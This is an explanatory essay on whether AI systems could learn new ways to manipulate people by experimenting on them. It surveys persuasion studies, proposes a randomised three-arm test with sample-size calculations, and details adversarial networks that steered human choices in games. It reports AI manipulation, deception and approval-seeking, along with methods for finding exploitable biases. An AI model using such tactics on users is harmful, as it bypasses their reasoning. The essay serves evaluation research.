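# Whether AI systems can discover weaknesses in human judgement by experimenting on people

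## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Conversational AI systems change what people believe and do, sometimes on an operator's instructions but often without any. Most research measures how strong this influence is. A narrower question is whether a system could learn, by interacting with people, ways of influencing them that its training data did not describe. A system that did this would in effect have done experimental psychology on the people it talks to, possibly without anyone planning it.

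An invented example shows what such learning involves. A city runs a chatbot that asks residents to join a recycling scheme, opening some conversations with a question about the household and others with a fact about the scheme. The question leads 300 of 1,000 people to sign up, compared with 260 of 1,000 for the fact, so the chatbot starts using the question more often. Advertisers run comparisons like this, called A/B tests, every day. In her 2021 essay *Risks from AI persuasion*, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes pointed out that the same method would give a persuasive AI a cheap training signal. She estimated that $100 million, at $20 an hour, would buy about 30 million ten-minute chats with people who then report their opinions.

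The chatbot experiments in four steps. It guesses that one opening may work better than another, probes by sending a message chosen at least partly to learn how a person responds, observes whether the person signs up, and updates what it does next. The guess can be a random variation in wording rather than a thought-out hypothesis, as long as something keeps the wordings that work.

With any real system, it matters who performs each step. If a marketing team wrote both openings and read the results, the team ran the experiment and the chatbot only delivered it. Argyle and colleagues (2025) recommend that division of labour to researchers who study political persuasion. The researchers still do the guessing and updating, but a language model can vary an argument in real time while holding tone and format steady, much like a well-trained confederate (an accomplice who plays a part in a laboratory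 study).

### What a model brings to the first conversation

Most of these systems are large language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. Their behaviour depends on their weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers spend weeks or months exposing a model to billions or trillions of examples of text and other content, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science.

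That text includes published work on the psychology of persuasion, such as textbooks on cognitive bias, sales manuals and reports of experiments. It also includes novels, which Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) note in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* contain examples of manipulation too subtle for developers to filter out easily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives a standard textbook example of a framing effect. Some evidence suggests that patients more readily choose an operation with a 90% survival rate than one with a 10% fatality rate, although the two figures describe the same operation. A pretrained model can exploit this effect without first testing it on anyone.

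Models do draw on that stock. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), models told to promote sponsored books used social proof (pointing to what other people choose) 33 percentage points more often for those books than for the others. They used personalisation, which means fitting a message to facts known or inferred about one person, 65 points more often. Without an instruction to persuade, they described both groups of books in nearly the same language. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) audited five models in everyday conversations and found that the models used persuasion unasked in virtually all the conversations, mostly through appeals to logic or numbers. The models could be recalling all of these techniques, and an evaluator has to separate recall from discovery.

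After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning. They let the model produce outputs, reward the desirable ones and penalise the rest, adjusting the weights so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Because people cannot score every output, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, on a sample of human judgements to predict how well people would respond to each output. They then use its scores to train the language model. Unlike pretraining, which passes on what people have written down, reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that scores well, including habits that nobody has ever described.

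Carroll and colleagues conclude that a system trained on human approval probably has an incentive to obtain approval by any means open to it. One possible example is the authoritative tone that models take even when they are wrong, which may have fooled the people who rated them. The models discussed in the paper are now outdated, but the argument is about the training method, which developers still use. Carroll and colleagues also caution that an incentive means only that training would reward a behaviour, and that a system may never act on it if the data are too few or the training too short.

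### Where the learning can happen

The update step can take place within one conversation, across many conversations, or in practice against a model of people.

Within one conversation, the system is normally a frozen model, meaning that its weights do not change while it is in use. The context, which is the text of the conversation so far, does change, and the model rereads it before each reply. If a person dismisses an argument about money but responds well to one about health, a frozen model can continue with health. This is an example of adaptive persuasion, which changes in response to how the person, or earlier people, reacted. When the conversation ends, the model loses the context and what it learned from it.

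Success in a single conversation does not show that any such learning took place, because a persuader can do well while finding out little about the particular person it is talking to. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's model o3 persuaded 66% of its human targets in the most realistic of three experiments, compared with 45% for human persuaders, by giving them large amounts of information. The same approach had failed in the first experiment, where the target was a program that required specific information and could penalise irrelevant disclosures.

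An AI system can carry a lesson from one conversation to the next only if the lesson is stored, either in the model's weights or in a memory. Training stores it in the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers gathering user feedback after release and improving their systems, often through continual fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. Developers also now give AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals with the help of software tools, a place to write notes. A model whose weights are frozen can then behave differently in its next conversation after reading its notes on the last thousand. Both routes need outcome feedback, which is information given to the system about whether an attempt at persuasion worked. The recycling chatbot gets this feedback automatically, because a resident either signs up or does not, but a chatbot that argues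 about politics usually gets no information about how its listener voted.

A system can practise without a live audience by using a model of people, which is a program fitted to human behaviour and used to predict how people would respond. A reward model is a narrow example, since it predicts only how people would rate an output. A commenter on the essay *slightly super persuasion will do*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, said that with a faithful enough simulation of someone, a system can try many arguments on it and keep the ones that work. Another commenter objected that minds are messy and that persuasion often depends on who is speaking, but admitted to having no real argument against the method. The method depends on how faithful the simulation is, because a system that practises on a simulation learns its quirks along with whatever it shares with people, and only a test on people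 can tell the two apart.

### Telling an effect from an accident

Both AI systems and scientists can easily mistake the cause of what they observe. Suppose the recycling chatbot had asked its question in the evening and stated its fact in the morning. If the question got better results, the reason might be that people online in the evening like recycling more. A randomised comparison removes this problem by assigning messages at random. The groups are then alike on average, so a difference in the results must come from the message or from luck.

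The result is the difference between the two percentages, measured in percentage points. In the example, 30% minus 26% is 4 points. Some of that difference may be due to chance. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error (the typical size of the chance variation in such a difference) is about 2 points, so the question's true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 8 points. With 100 people in each group, the standard error is more than 6 points, which is larger than the difference itself. Detecting small effects therefore takes a great many probes, usually more than a psychology department can send, though a popular chatbot can send enough.

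Comparing two openings shows which is better, but not whether either increases sign-ups. To find that out, the city needs a third group that never meets the chatbot. The persuasive effect is the difference, in percentage points, between people who met the persuader and a comparison group that did not. If 20% of the third group sign up anyway, the persuasive effect is 10 points for the question and 6 for the fact.

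The meaning of a measured effect depends on what the comparison group does. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, people rated a belief from 0 to 100 before and after an exchange of at least five turns with a model. The control group read information cards that also favoured one side. The study therefore measures how much more a conversation changes beliefs than one-sided reading does, which is a stricter test than comparison with no intervention. Measured effects can be substantial. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans across four experiments, which Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, puts at 18,978 conversations.

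### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is any attempt to change what a person believes or does by communicating with them. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses a person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias. Deception, which means deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief, is one form of manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues nest the terms the same way.

Other researchers relate these terms differently, which makes results hard to compare. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), on AI agents that influence each other, treats deception as a separate process from persuasion, with its own skills, such as identifying what the target cannot check. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) classes a system as a deceiver rather than a persuader if it does not act as though the claim it promotes is true. An evaluator can apply this test by changing a system's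 inputs and watching its behaviour, without settling what the system believes. The test also catches deception that involves no lies, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of someone who tries to keep another person off a plane by talking about real, recent crashes.

The boundary between manipulation and honest persuasion is less settled. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as often covert, and some philosophers define it as hidden influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, revised in March 2026, objects that people count nagging and guilt trips as manipulation even though both are visible to their targets. Defining manipulation as any non-rational influence is too broad, since it includes graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for an interview. Defining it as trickery leaves out peer pressure, while defining it as pressure leaves out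 misdirection. A surgeon who mentions the survival rate because it will sway the patient is hard to classify under several of these accounts. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) suggests that there may often be no clear line, as when a speaker selects true facts to support a case.

An experiment on opinion change will not settle the dispute, because a 10-point shift looks the same whatever caused it. Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative cues separately from changes in belief and behaviour, and found that how often the cues appeared did not consistently predict success. Weakness is the more useful term for the question of discovery. It means a regular feature of how people judge or choose that lets an influencer move them without giving better reasons. The framing effect is a weakness by this definition, whether or not the surgeon who uses it is a manipulator.

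### The concern and the doubt

If a system can complete the four steps on its own, its influence is not limited to exploiting biases that people have already written about. The known biases are those that psychologists thought to test for, on the volunteers they could afford. A system with millions of conversations and a record of their outcomes could find regularities too small or too odd for anyone to have looked for, and could use them without naming or understanding them. Its developers might not understand them either, and nobody can warn people about a tactic that nobody has identified. This could also happen without anyone intending it. Barnes expected that training on naive customer feedback would tend to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear. Carroll and colleagues point to a partial precedent in social media companies, which had to push angry posts and clickbait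 down their rankings. Recommendation programs may have learned from clicks that such posts hold attention, though Carroll and colleagues allow that network effects and the supply of such content explain at least part of the posts' prominence.

However, there may be few weaknesses left to find. Barnes herself raised this doubt, reasoning that our ancestors gained from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, so natural selection should have left few easy ways to manipulate people. Feedback is also less informative than it looks, because what people report straight after a conversation may not be what they believe, and evidence of lasting change is much harder to collect.

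Experiments give the doubt some support. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that post-training (the training a model gets after pretraining) and prompting increased persuasiveness more than personalisation or a larger model did. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, concludes that all of psychology's persuasive tricks matter less than supporting a claim with facts. The Decoder's *AI persuades best by overwhelming people with information* contrasts the result with the warning by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about "superhuman persuasion", but adds that the information worked even when some of it was untrue. This makes the result less reassuring, because people who are persuaded by many claims they cannot check have not clearly received better reasons. A readiness to be persuaded this way would itself be a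 weakness.

The tricks that performed poorly were ones that researchers already knew and chose to test, so their failure is only indirect evidence about unknown tricks. The evolutionary argument has a similar gap, because it concerns people who face one human persuader at a time. Our ancestors never faced a speaker that sends the same probe to a hundred thousand strangers and records every answer. Such a program would still have to look for weaknesses that had survived natural selection and that advertisers had not found.

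## Deciding what would count as a yes

Suppose that after some months of feedback the recycling chatbot starts telling residents their collection day before it mentions the scheme, though nobody instructed it to, and sign-ups rise. An evaluator can call this a discovery about people only after establishing what the chatbot could already do and whether the new habit caused the rise. The evaluator should set the criteria for both before the experiment, because almost any change in behaviour can look like a discovery to someone who has just noticed it.

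### Three readings of "never trained on"

When people say that a model was never trained on a tactic, they may mean that the tactic is absent from the training text, that training never rewarded it, or that the model had no information about the particular person. A system can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

The strictest reading is that the tactic must be absent from the training text, so that no document describes it or shows anyone using it. A single transcript of a salesperson using the tactic without naming it would rule it out.

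A tactic can also appear many times in the training text without training rewarding it. Developers who train a chatbot to answer questions politely have no reason to reward the closing techniques in a sales manual. If the chatbot later starts using one of these techniques because residents respond to it, the chatbot has learned that the technique works on them, but it got the technique from the manual.

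How far reward can take a model beyond what it learned from text depends on the kind of reward. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) examines this in an artificial setting where models generate sequences. Sparse reward, which gives the model little feedback until it succeeds, could not teach a behaviour that the original model practically never produced, because there were no attempts for training to strengthen, but a sufficiently dense and accurate reward could. This setting differs greatly from conversation, but outcome feedback from people is also usually sparse, with one sign-up or one rating for a whole exchange. If a model improves with such feedback, it is therefore more likely to have increased its use of an old tactic than to have discovered a new one.

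An AI system can easily meet the standard if it only has to discover something new about a particular person. For example, a chatbot might find out that the resident at number 12 worries about smells from the bin, a fact that wasn't in its training text, and address that worry. Any competent canvasser does the same, and the chatbot has learned nothing about human judgement in general.

Whether a system has discovered a weakness therefore depends mainly on whether its training text already described that weakness. The other two readings still matter for safety, since a system that learns which known tactic works, or on whom, may influence people more than before.

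### Grades of novelty

Findings also differ in how new they are. The examples in the table are invented.

| Finding | Example | How an evaluator could recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| A documented bias recalled | The chatbot says that most of the street has joined | The model names the tactic before it has talked to anyone |
| A documented bias found in one individual | One resident responds to what neighbours do but not to savings | The tactic is known, and only the fact about the resident is new |
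| A new combination or timing of known tactics | Mentioning the neighbours helps only after the resident has asked a question | The parts are known, but together they do more than their separate effects predict |
| A regularity nobody had described | Some feature of the messages raises sign-ups, and no known bias predicts it | No prior list or publication contains it, and the effect goes when the feature goes |

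Finding a regularity in human judgement that nobody has described before would be a clear yes. Recalling a known weakness would not count. Finding a bias in one individual would not count either, because it shows the separate ability to learn about a particular person.

New combinations of tactics are harder to judge because almost any long conversation will contain one that nobody has written about. Twenty known tactics make 190 pairs and 6,840 ordered sequences of three, and psychologists have tested very few of them. A combination should therefore count only if its effect is larger than the sum of its parts' separate effects. An evaluator can check this by assigning people at random to tactic A, tactic B, both or neither. If A alone adds 2 points, B alone adds 3 and both together add 9, the combination adds 4 points beyond the 5 expected.

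Novelty is also separate from learning. A system that had never used a framing effect might learn from feedback that it works, but the effect would not be new, because psychologists described it long ago. Another system might produce an undescribed tactic in its first conversation, by luck or by analogy, without having learned anything from people. A yes requires both novelty and learning, and the test needs separate parts to establish them.

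### A test in steps

No one appears to have published a complete test of this kind. The design below combines standard methods from psychology, medical trials and research on how models are trained.

Before the model has talked to anyone, the evaluator should prompt a separate copy to predict which tactics will work on this task and audience, rank them, and estimate the effect of each. Using a separate copy keeps the list out of the context of the copy that will later learn. The evaluator should repeat the request in many wordings and pool the answers, since a tactic may appear in one answer and be missing from another.

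The evaluator should also record what the model does by default. Poungpeth and colleagues found that their models relied mostly on logic and numbers, while people replying to the same topics on Reddit more often used negative emotion and the testimony of non-experts. If feedback led such a model to tell emotional stories, its behaviour would change sharply, but it would be using a method already common among Reddit users.

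The experiment then compares three arms (randomly assigned groups of people). The first group talks to a system that receives true outcome feedback. The second talks to the shuffled-feedback control, which receives the same feedback attached to the wrong conversations. The third talks to a frozen model with the best textbook prompt, which instructs it to use the most effective tactic already known. All three systems should start from the same model.

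The gain from learning is the result with true feedback minus the result with shuffled feedback. Suppose the persuasive effect is 14 points with true feedback, 11 with shuffled feedback and 12 for the frozen model, which represents the best documented method. The gain from learning is then 3 points, and the system beats the best documented method by 2. If the frozen model had scored 16, the system would still have learned something, but only what a textbook could have supplied.

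A comparison of the system before and after training would be hard to interpret, because training changes a model even when the feedback carries no information. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) starts from the finding that language models can improve when they receive rewards at random. In one of its experiments, two checkpoints (saved stages of the same model's training) received the same responses and the same random rewards, but the outcomes still differed. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) suggests one mechanism, in which random rewards mainly change how varied a model's outputs are. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024) gave random rewards to the same share of the text as the real rewards and found no improvement. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* reports a catastrophic loss of ability when models trained on random rewards with a broad range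 of prompts.

None of this work is about persuading people, but it shows that researchers can't assume how the control will perform. If shuffled feedback damages the model, subtracting the control's result exaggerates the gain from learning. This is another reason to include the frozen model, since a system that beats the control but not the frozen model may only have avoided the damage.

The evaluator should shuffle outcomes only between conversations on the same issue with people who began with similar views, because some issues and some people are easier to move than others. Both systems then receive the same information about who is persuadable, and the control loses only the link between what it said and the outcome. The control is weaker for a system that learns by keeping notes, because such a system can see from the conversation that a resident sounded pleased, whatever outcome the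 evaluator attaches to it. The comparison then measures what the outcome feedback adds, but not what the system learned from the replies.

The evaluator should also train several systems in each arm. A single training run can drift towards a good style by chance, and testing that one system on thousands of people would only measure the chance result more precisely. *Probe with Participation Trophies* used 16 paired repetitions for this kind of comparison.

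The choice of textbook prompt matters too, because any learner will look good against a weak one. *The levers of political persuasion*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, compared eight prompts assigned at random. An instruction to supply facts and evidence did best, beating a bare instruction to be persuasive by 2.29 points. Two techniques from the political persuasion literature, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the bare instruction. The best prompt still works on a recent model. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) used it with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra in July 2026 for *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, attitudes moved by 12.6 points between the start and end of the conversation. They moved only 6.3 points among participants who had read the chatbot's instructions beforehand, so the three arms must also tell people the same things about the system.

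### The nearest published tests

The levers study also comes closest to the three-arm comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict, at each turn, how far the person's opinion would move. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the person received the one with the highest score. This raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 points for open-source models and by 0.63 points on average for models that their developers had already trained extensively. The models are now more than a year old, and current ones might show larger gains or none.

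The study compared the models with and without the reward model, and its published methods describe no control using a reward model trained on shuffled outcomes. Such a control would also have picked one reply in 12 by some rule, perhaps by length, and that rule might have helped for reasons unrelated to the feedback. The reward model could choose only among replies the persuading model had already written, so it was better suited to promoting existing habits than to finding new ones.

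One tactic the reward model promoted, supplying more facts, was already documented. The open-source models made 1.15 more factual claims per conversation. Across the study's prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. If that rate held here, the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain. The rate may not carry over from prompts to reward models, and the rest of the gain could come from other known tactics that nobody counted. Still, an evaluator should look for undescribed tactics in unexplained gains like this one.

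Other designs leave out more of what a yes would require. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used reinforcement learning to make even small models more persuasive, but in environments built from records of people persuading one another. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, 2025) combined a language model with a bandit, a program that learns from results which option to choose. The bandit chose the type of message and the language model wrote it. Such a system can learn which of the listed types works best but cannot add new ones.

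Researchers have also given human persuaders outcome feedback. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the later version of their study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) let 43 elite debaters see how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person. The debaters could also practise against the AI that had beaten them and read what it would have said in their place. They then made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. Even a large improvement would have been hard to interpret, because the debaters were given feedback, practice and examples to imitate all at once, and no group was shown results that didn't match its conversations.

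### Checking a suspected tactic

If the system with true feedback does better than the other two, the evaluator still has to find out why. Reading the conversations will suggest a tactic, but the explanation may be wrong. The evaluator then has to repeat the finding on new people, remove the suspected tactic, and search the literature for it.

Testing on new people is necessary because the best result in a large search is always partly luck. Suppose a team tries 50 useless tactics on 256 people each and compares them with a control group. If opinions have a standard deviation (the typical distance of individual answers from their average) of 20 points, the best of the 50 will appear nearly 3 points better than the control by chance alone. When the team tests that tactic on new people, it will, on average, show no effect. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, from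 the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, followed this procedure without any AI. It used pre-tests to choose four messages, then tested them on new participants against both no message and a standard public health message. Including the standard message helped separate the effect of a particular wording from the effect of any reminder.

Removing a tactic tests whether it explains the effect. If the chatbot gains sign-ups by mentioning the collection day first, an otherwise identical version that never does so should lose the gain. In the study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a similar test by making the AI write messages of human length at human speed. Its lead of 4.1 points over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction also cut the number of factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12, and made people enjoy the conversation less. The advantage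 therefore came from something about the speed and volume of the text, but the study doesn't show which part mattered.

Removing a tactic can be difficult because models follow instructions loosely. In that study, some models kept writing messages that were too long and others wrote messages that were too short, so the researchers reset the requested length every day. For example, if the target average is 50 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of the conversations, its remaining messages must average about 43. An evaluator who forbids a tactic without counting how often it still occurs may wrongly conclude that it did not matter.

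The literature search comes last because it needs a precise description of the tactic. It should cover marketing, sales, negotiation and fraud as well as psychology, and look for the mechanism, since the same trick often has several names. People who do not know which system produced the tactic should judge whether an older description matches it. Outsiders may have trouble checking the result. For example, the UK AI Security Institute, which supported the study of expert persuaders, does not share most of its transcripts, partly because conversations labelled with their outcomes could be used to train persuasive models.

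### How many people the test needs

An experiment can fail by reporting a difference that does not exist or by missing one that does. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of the former, called the significance level, and aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, called power. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, gives a rule for this standard case that is short enough to memorise:

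n = 16 s² / d²

Here n is the number of people in each arm, s is the standard deviation of the outcome and d is the difference to detect. The rule follows from the standard error of a difference between two averages, which is s√(2/n). A result is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For 80% of experiments to exceed that threshold, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors above it, so d must be 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives 15.7 s²/d², and Lehr rounds the 15.7 up to 16.

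With a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a difference of 5 points takes 256 people per arm, and detecting a difference of 1 point takes 6,400. The number of people needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so halving the difference quadruples it.

Testing many tactics at once requires more participants. At the 5% level, 50 useless tactics would produce two or three false discoveries on average. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.1% here. *Inter-Agent Influence* applies this correction to as many as 216 comparisons in its study of AI agents. At the 0.1% level, 3.29 replaces 1.96 in the general formula from Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists*, and the factor of 16 rises to about 34. The table assumes a standard deviation of 20 points.

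| Difference to detect | People per arm, one comparison | People per arm, 50 tactics | Total for 50 tactics and one control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 256 | 544 | 27,744 |
| 2 points | 1,600 | 3,400 | 173,400 |
| 1 point | 6,400 | 13,600 | 693,600 |

A standard deviation of 20 points is realistic. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr report a standard deviation of 27.08 for attitudes after the conversation, on a scale from 0 to 100. Much of that spread existed beforehand, and researchers can subtract it if they ask for people's opinions before the conversation. In planning their study, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr assumed that earlier attitudes would explain 45% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation), which leaves a standard deviation of about 20. The uncertainty in their final results implies about 19.5. Other measures are noisier. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive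 Abilities* (2026) based its planning on a five-point scale and a pilot study. Those figures, stretched to 100 points and adjusted in a similar way, give a standard deviation of about 25. Detecting a 1-point difference would then take around 10,000 people per arm.

Outcomes with only two values, such as signing up or not, are noisier still. Lehr's rule applies to them if s² is p(1 − p), where p is the average share of people who say yes. For the recycling chatbot's two openings, with 30% and 26% signing up, the rule gives about 2,000 people per opening, twice as many as the city used. When p is near 50%, detecting a difference of 1 percentage point takes 40,000 people per arm. Detecting a special effect of a combination takes four times as many people in total as detecting a simple difference of the same size, because the estimate depends on four uncertain averages.

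The differences worth looking for are small. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* found that whole messages moved support by about 2 to 4 points compared with a control, so one tactic within a message should add less. The levers study is a more direct guide, with gains from the reward model of 2.32 and 0.63 points. Detecting gains of those sizes takes about 1,200 and 16,000 people per arm, respectively.

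Most studies are too small for this. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 participants in three arms, and *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) planned for the same number to detect a 3-point difference. A study with 500 people per arm and a standard deviation of 20 can reliably detect a difference of about 3.6 points or more. Hackenburg and colleagues aimed for about 1,000 conversations with each group of human persuaders, which lowers the smallest detectable difference to 2.5 points.

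Studies that try many messages usually have even fewer participants per message. *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* tested 60 newspaper articles on 935 climate sceptics, or about 15 readers per article. That was enough to estimate the average effect of reading such articles, which was the aim, but a single article would have had to move opinions by about 20 points to stand out on its own.

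Searching 50 tactics for a 1-point advantage would take nearly 700,000 people, about nine times the 76,977 in the levers study. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, according to the study of expert persuaders. Few of these conversations come with a usable outcome, but if one user in a thousand supplied one, 100 million weekly users would complete the search in seven weeks. Academic researchers would have no practical way to check the results.

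A verdict of no also requires a large study, because a small one that finds no significant gain has not shown that there is none. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr dealt with this problem when they tested whether labelling a chatbot as AI makes it less persuasive. They decided in advance to treat a difference within 3.7 points in either direction as negligible, then showed that their data excluded anything larger. Ruling out a gain from learning of more than 1 point in the same way would require about 6,900 people per arm, slightly more than detecting a 1-point gain would.

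### Whether anyone can prove that a tactic is new

Even a perfect experiment could not rule out that a system learned a tactic from its training text. That text is vast and developers seldom publish it, so a tactic that appears in no journal may still appear in an old forum post or a novel, and failing to find it in a search would not prove it was absent. The same concern arises in research on random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* discusses possible contamination of the Qwen2.5-Math models, meaning that problems used to test them may already have been in their training text. If so, an apparent gain from training could be partly recall.

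The advance ranking answers much of this objection by replacing the claim about the text with one that an evaluator can test, namely that the model neither named nor used the tactic before the feedback and did both afterwards. The model might have known the tactic but carelessly left it off its list. To check, the evaluator can show the tactic to a fresh copy of the original model, mixed in with invented ones, and ask which would work best. If the copy picks it out, the model probably already knew it. The evaluator can ask the shuffled-feedback control the same question. If the control has begun to name the tactic too, further training of any kind was enough to bring it out, and the model did not learn it from people's reactions.

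A model might still have learned a tactic that no question elicits, or might withhold it. The ranking therefore shows that the feedback made the tactic usable, but not that the tactic was never in the text. This difference matters little for safety if a panel of experts and a literature search also failed to produce the tactic.

A network that starts from random weights and is trained only on records of people's choices cannot be recalling a weakness from text, so any weakness it exploits must come from those records. Even a bias that psychologists documented decades ago would count as the network's own discovery. Such a network can show that a machine is able to find weaknesses from behaviour alone. But it cannot hold a conversation, so the ranking and the three arms are still needed to tell whether a particular chatbot has done the same.

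## Finding weaknesses by practising on a model of people

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used a network trained only on records of choices to look for ways of steering people. The study predates today's AI systems and involves no language, but it is still the clearest demonstration of the method. The researchers published each step and tested the result on people whose behaviour was not in the training data.

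They first fitted a network, which they called the learner model, to the choices of people playing a simple game under ordinary conditions. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, to push the learner model towards a behaviour they had chosen by controlling what happened in the game. The adversary's reward depended on whether the learner model behaved as intended. The learner model's weights did not change during this stage.

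Practising directly on people would have taken too long. For one game, the researchers trained the adversary in 18 configurations, checked each at nine points during training and ran 2,000 simulated games at every check. They ran 324,000 games just to select the best version, while the final test used 157 people.

### Fitting a network to people's choices

The learner model is a recurrent neural network, which keeps an internal state that summarises the game so far. On each turn, the network takes in the person's last choice, whether it earned a reward and what is on the screen. It then updates its state and assigns a probability to each possible next choice. To fit the network, the researchers adjusted its weights, written Θ, to make this total as small as possible:

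L(Θ) = −Σₙ Σₜ log πₙₜ(aₙₜ)

Here aₙₜ is the choice that person n made on turn t, and πₙₜ(aₙₜ) is the probability the network had given that choice. The sums run over all people and all their turns. Each choice adds a penalty, which is larger when the network gave the choice a lower probability. A choice with a predicted probability of 80% adds 0.22, one with 50% adds 0.69, and one with 10% adds 2.30.

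The network can reduce the total only by picking up regularities in how people choose, so it can learn a weakness that nobody has named or described. The *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* reports that the networks had only 10 units for the first game, 8 for the second and 3 for the third. The researchers kept them small to limit bad predictions in situations the original players had never faced.

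### Steering people in three games

In the first game, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a happy face if their choice earned a reward or a sad face if it did not. The adversary's goal was to make them prefer one square, the target. Before each choice it decided which squares would give a reward, but over the whole game it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square. A player with no preference would choose the target half the time. The 157 new players chose it 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the learner model.

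The adversary achieved this mainly by timing the rewards. In simulated games, it first rewarded choices of the target until the player settled on it. It then assigned rewards to the other square on turns when the player was unlikely to choose it, so these rewards counted towards the required 25 but the player did not collect them. Some simulated players tended to alternate. After trying the other square and finding nothing, such a player usually went back to the target, and the adversary put a reward on the square the player had just left.

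It is debatable how far this is a flaw in human judgement, because players saw only the results of their own choices and drew a sensible conclusion from misleading evidence. Any learner in that position could be misled in the same way. The researchers also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's value, and the adversary steered it to the target 73.4% of the time.

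However, the reward schedule that worked on people was specific to them. When the researchers ran the human-tuned adversary against the artificial learner, the learner chose the target only 55.2% of the time, barely above chance. The adversary tuned to Q-learning did little better against simulated people, at 58.1%. A few early rewards kept the artificial learner choosing the target as long as the other square had never given a reward, so the adversary could save most of the other square's rewards for the end. The human-tuned schedule relied on predicting when a player would choose the other square, based on habits that Q-learning may not have, such as alternating between squares.

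The second game asked people to press the space bar when they saw a common shape and to hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in 10% of the 350 trials. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes. People made an average of 11.7 errors with the adversary's order, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary placed more of the rare shapes late in the game, when people were more likely to make mistakes, but spread them out enough to keep people from becoming more cautious. It did not see anyone's responses and so could not adapt to individuals, which means this tactic exploited a tendency that people share. The evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would provide, because the researchers collected the random-order data first and the adversary's data afterwards.

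In the third game, which involved trust, a human investor received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could pass some to a trustee. The researchers tripled the amount passed on, and the trustee decided how much to return. To fit the learner model, they recorded how 232 people reacted to a trustee that repaid at random. They then trained an adversary to earn as much as possible in the trustee's place. It repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. Against 209 new people, it earned significantly more than the random trustee had.

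A second adversary, trained by the same method to equalise the two players' earnings, narrowed the gap in games with 155 people. Like the first, it began with high repayments, because an investor who passes on fewer than 5 units ends the round ahead whatever the trustee returns.

### How new the discoveries were

The adversaries had no psychology text to draw on, so by the grades of novelty their strategies were discoveries rather than recall. It is less clear whether psychologists would have learned anything new from them. Paying out only some of the time to maintain a habit is a long-established technique, and confidence tricksters build trust before they exploit it. Dezfouli and colleagues describe the strategies as implicit generalisations of traditional cognitive biases, and leave the comparison with those biases to later research. The timing of the strategies may have been new, but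 the researchers did not search the literature to check.

The adversaries also experimented only on the learner model. People supplied the data beforehand and took part in the test afterwards, while the researchers chose the games, the goals and the limits on what the adversary could do. Those limits left very little to search, because the adversary had only four possible moves per turn in the first game, two in the second and five in the third. None of these moves contained an argument. A chatbot's possible replies are practically unlimited, and each can change how the listener understands every later sentence.

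### From games to AI assistants

Later studies applied the method to people using AI advice. *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) placed an AI assistant in 25 teams of three students, and each team answered 25 rounds of trivia questions. After answering alone, the students saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question and divided influence points among themselves and the assistant. A team's score was the number of points it gave to members who were right.

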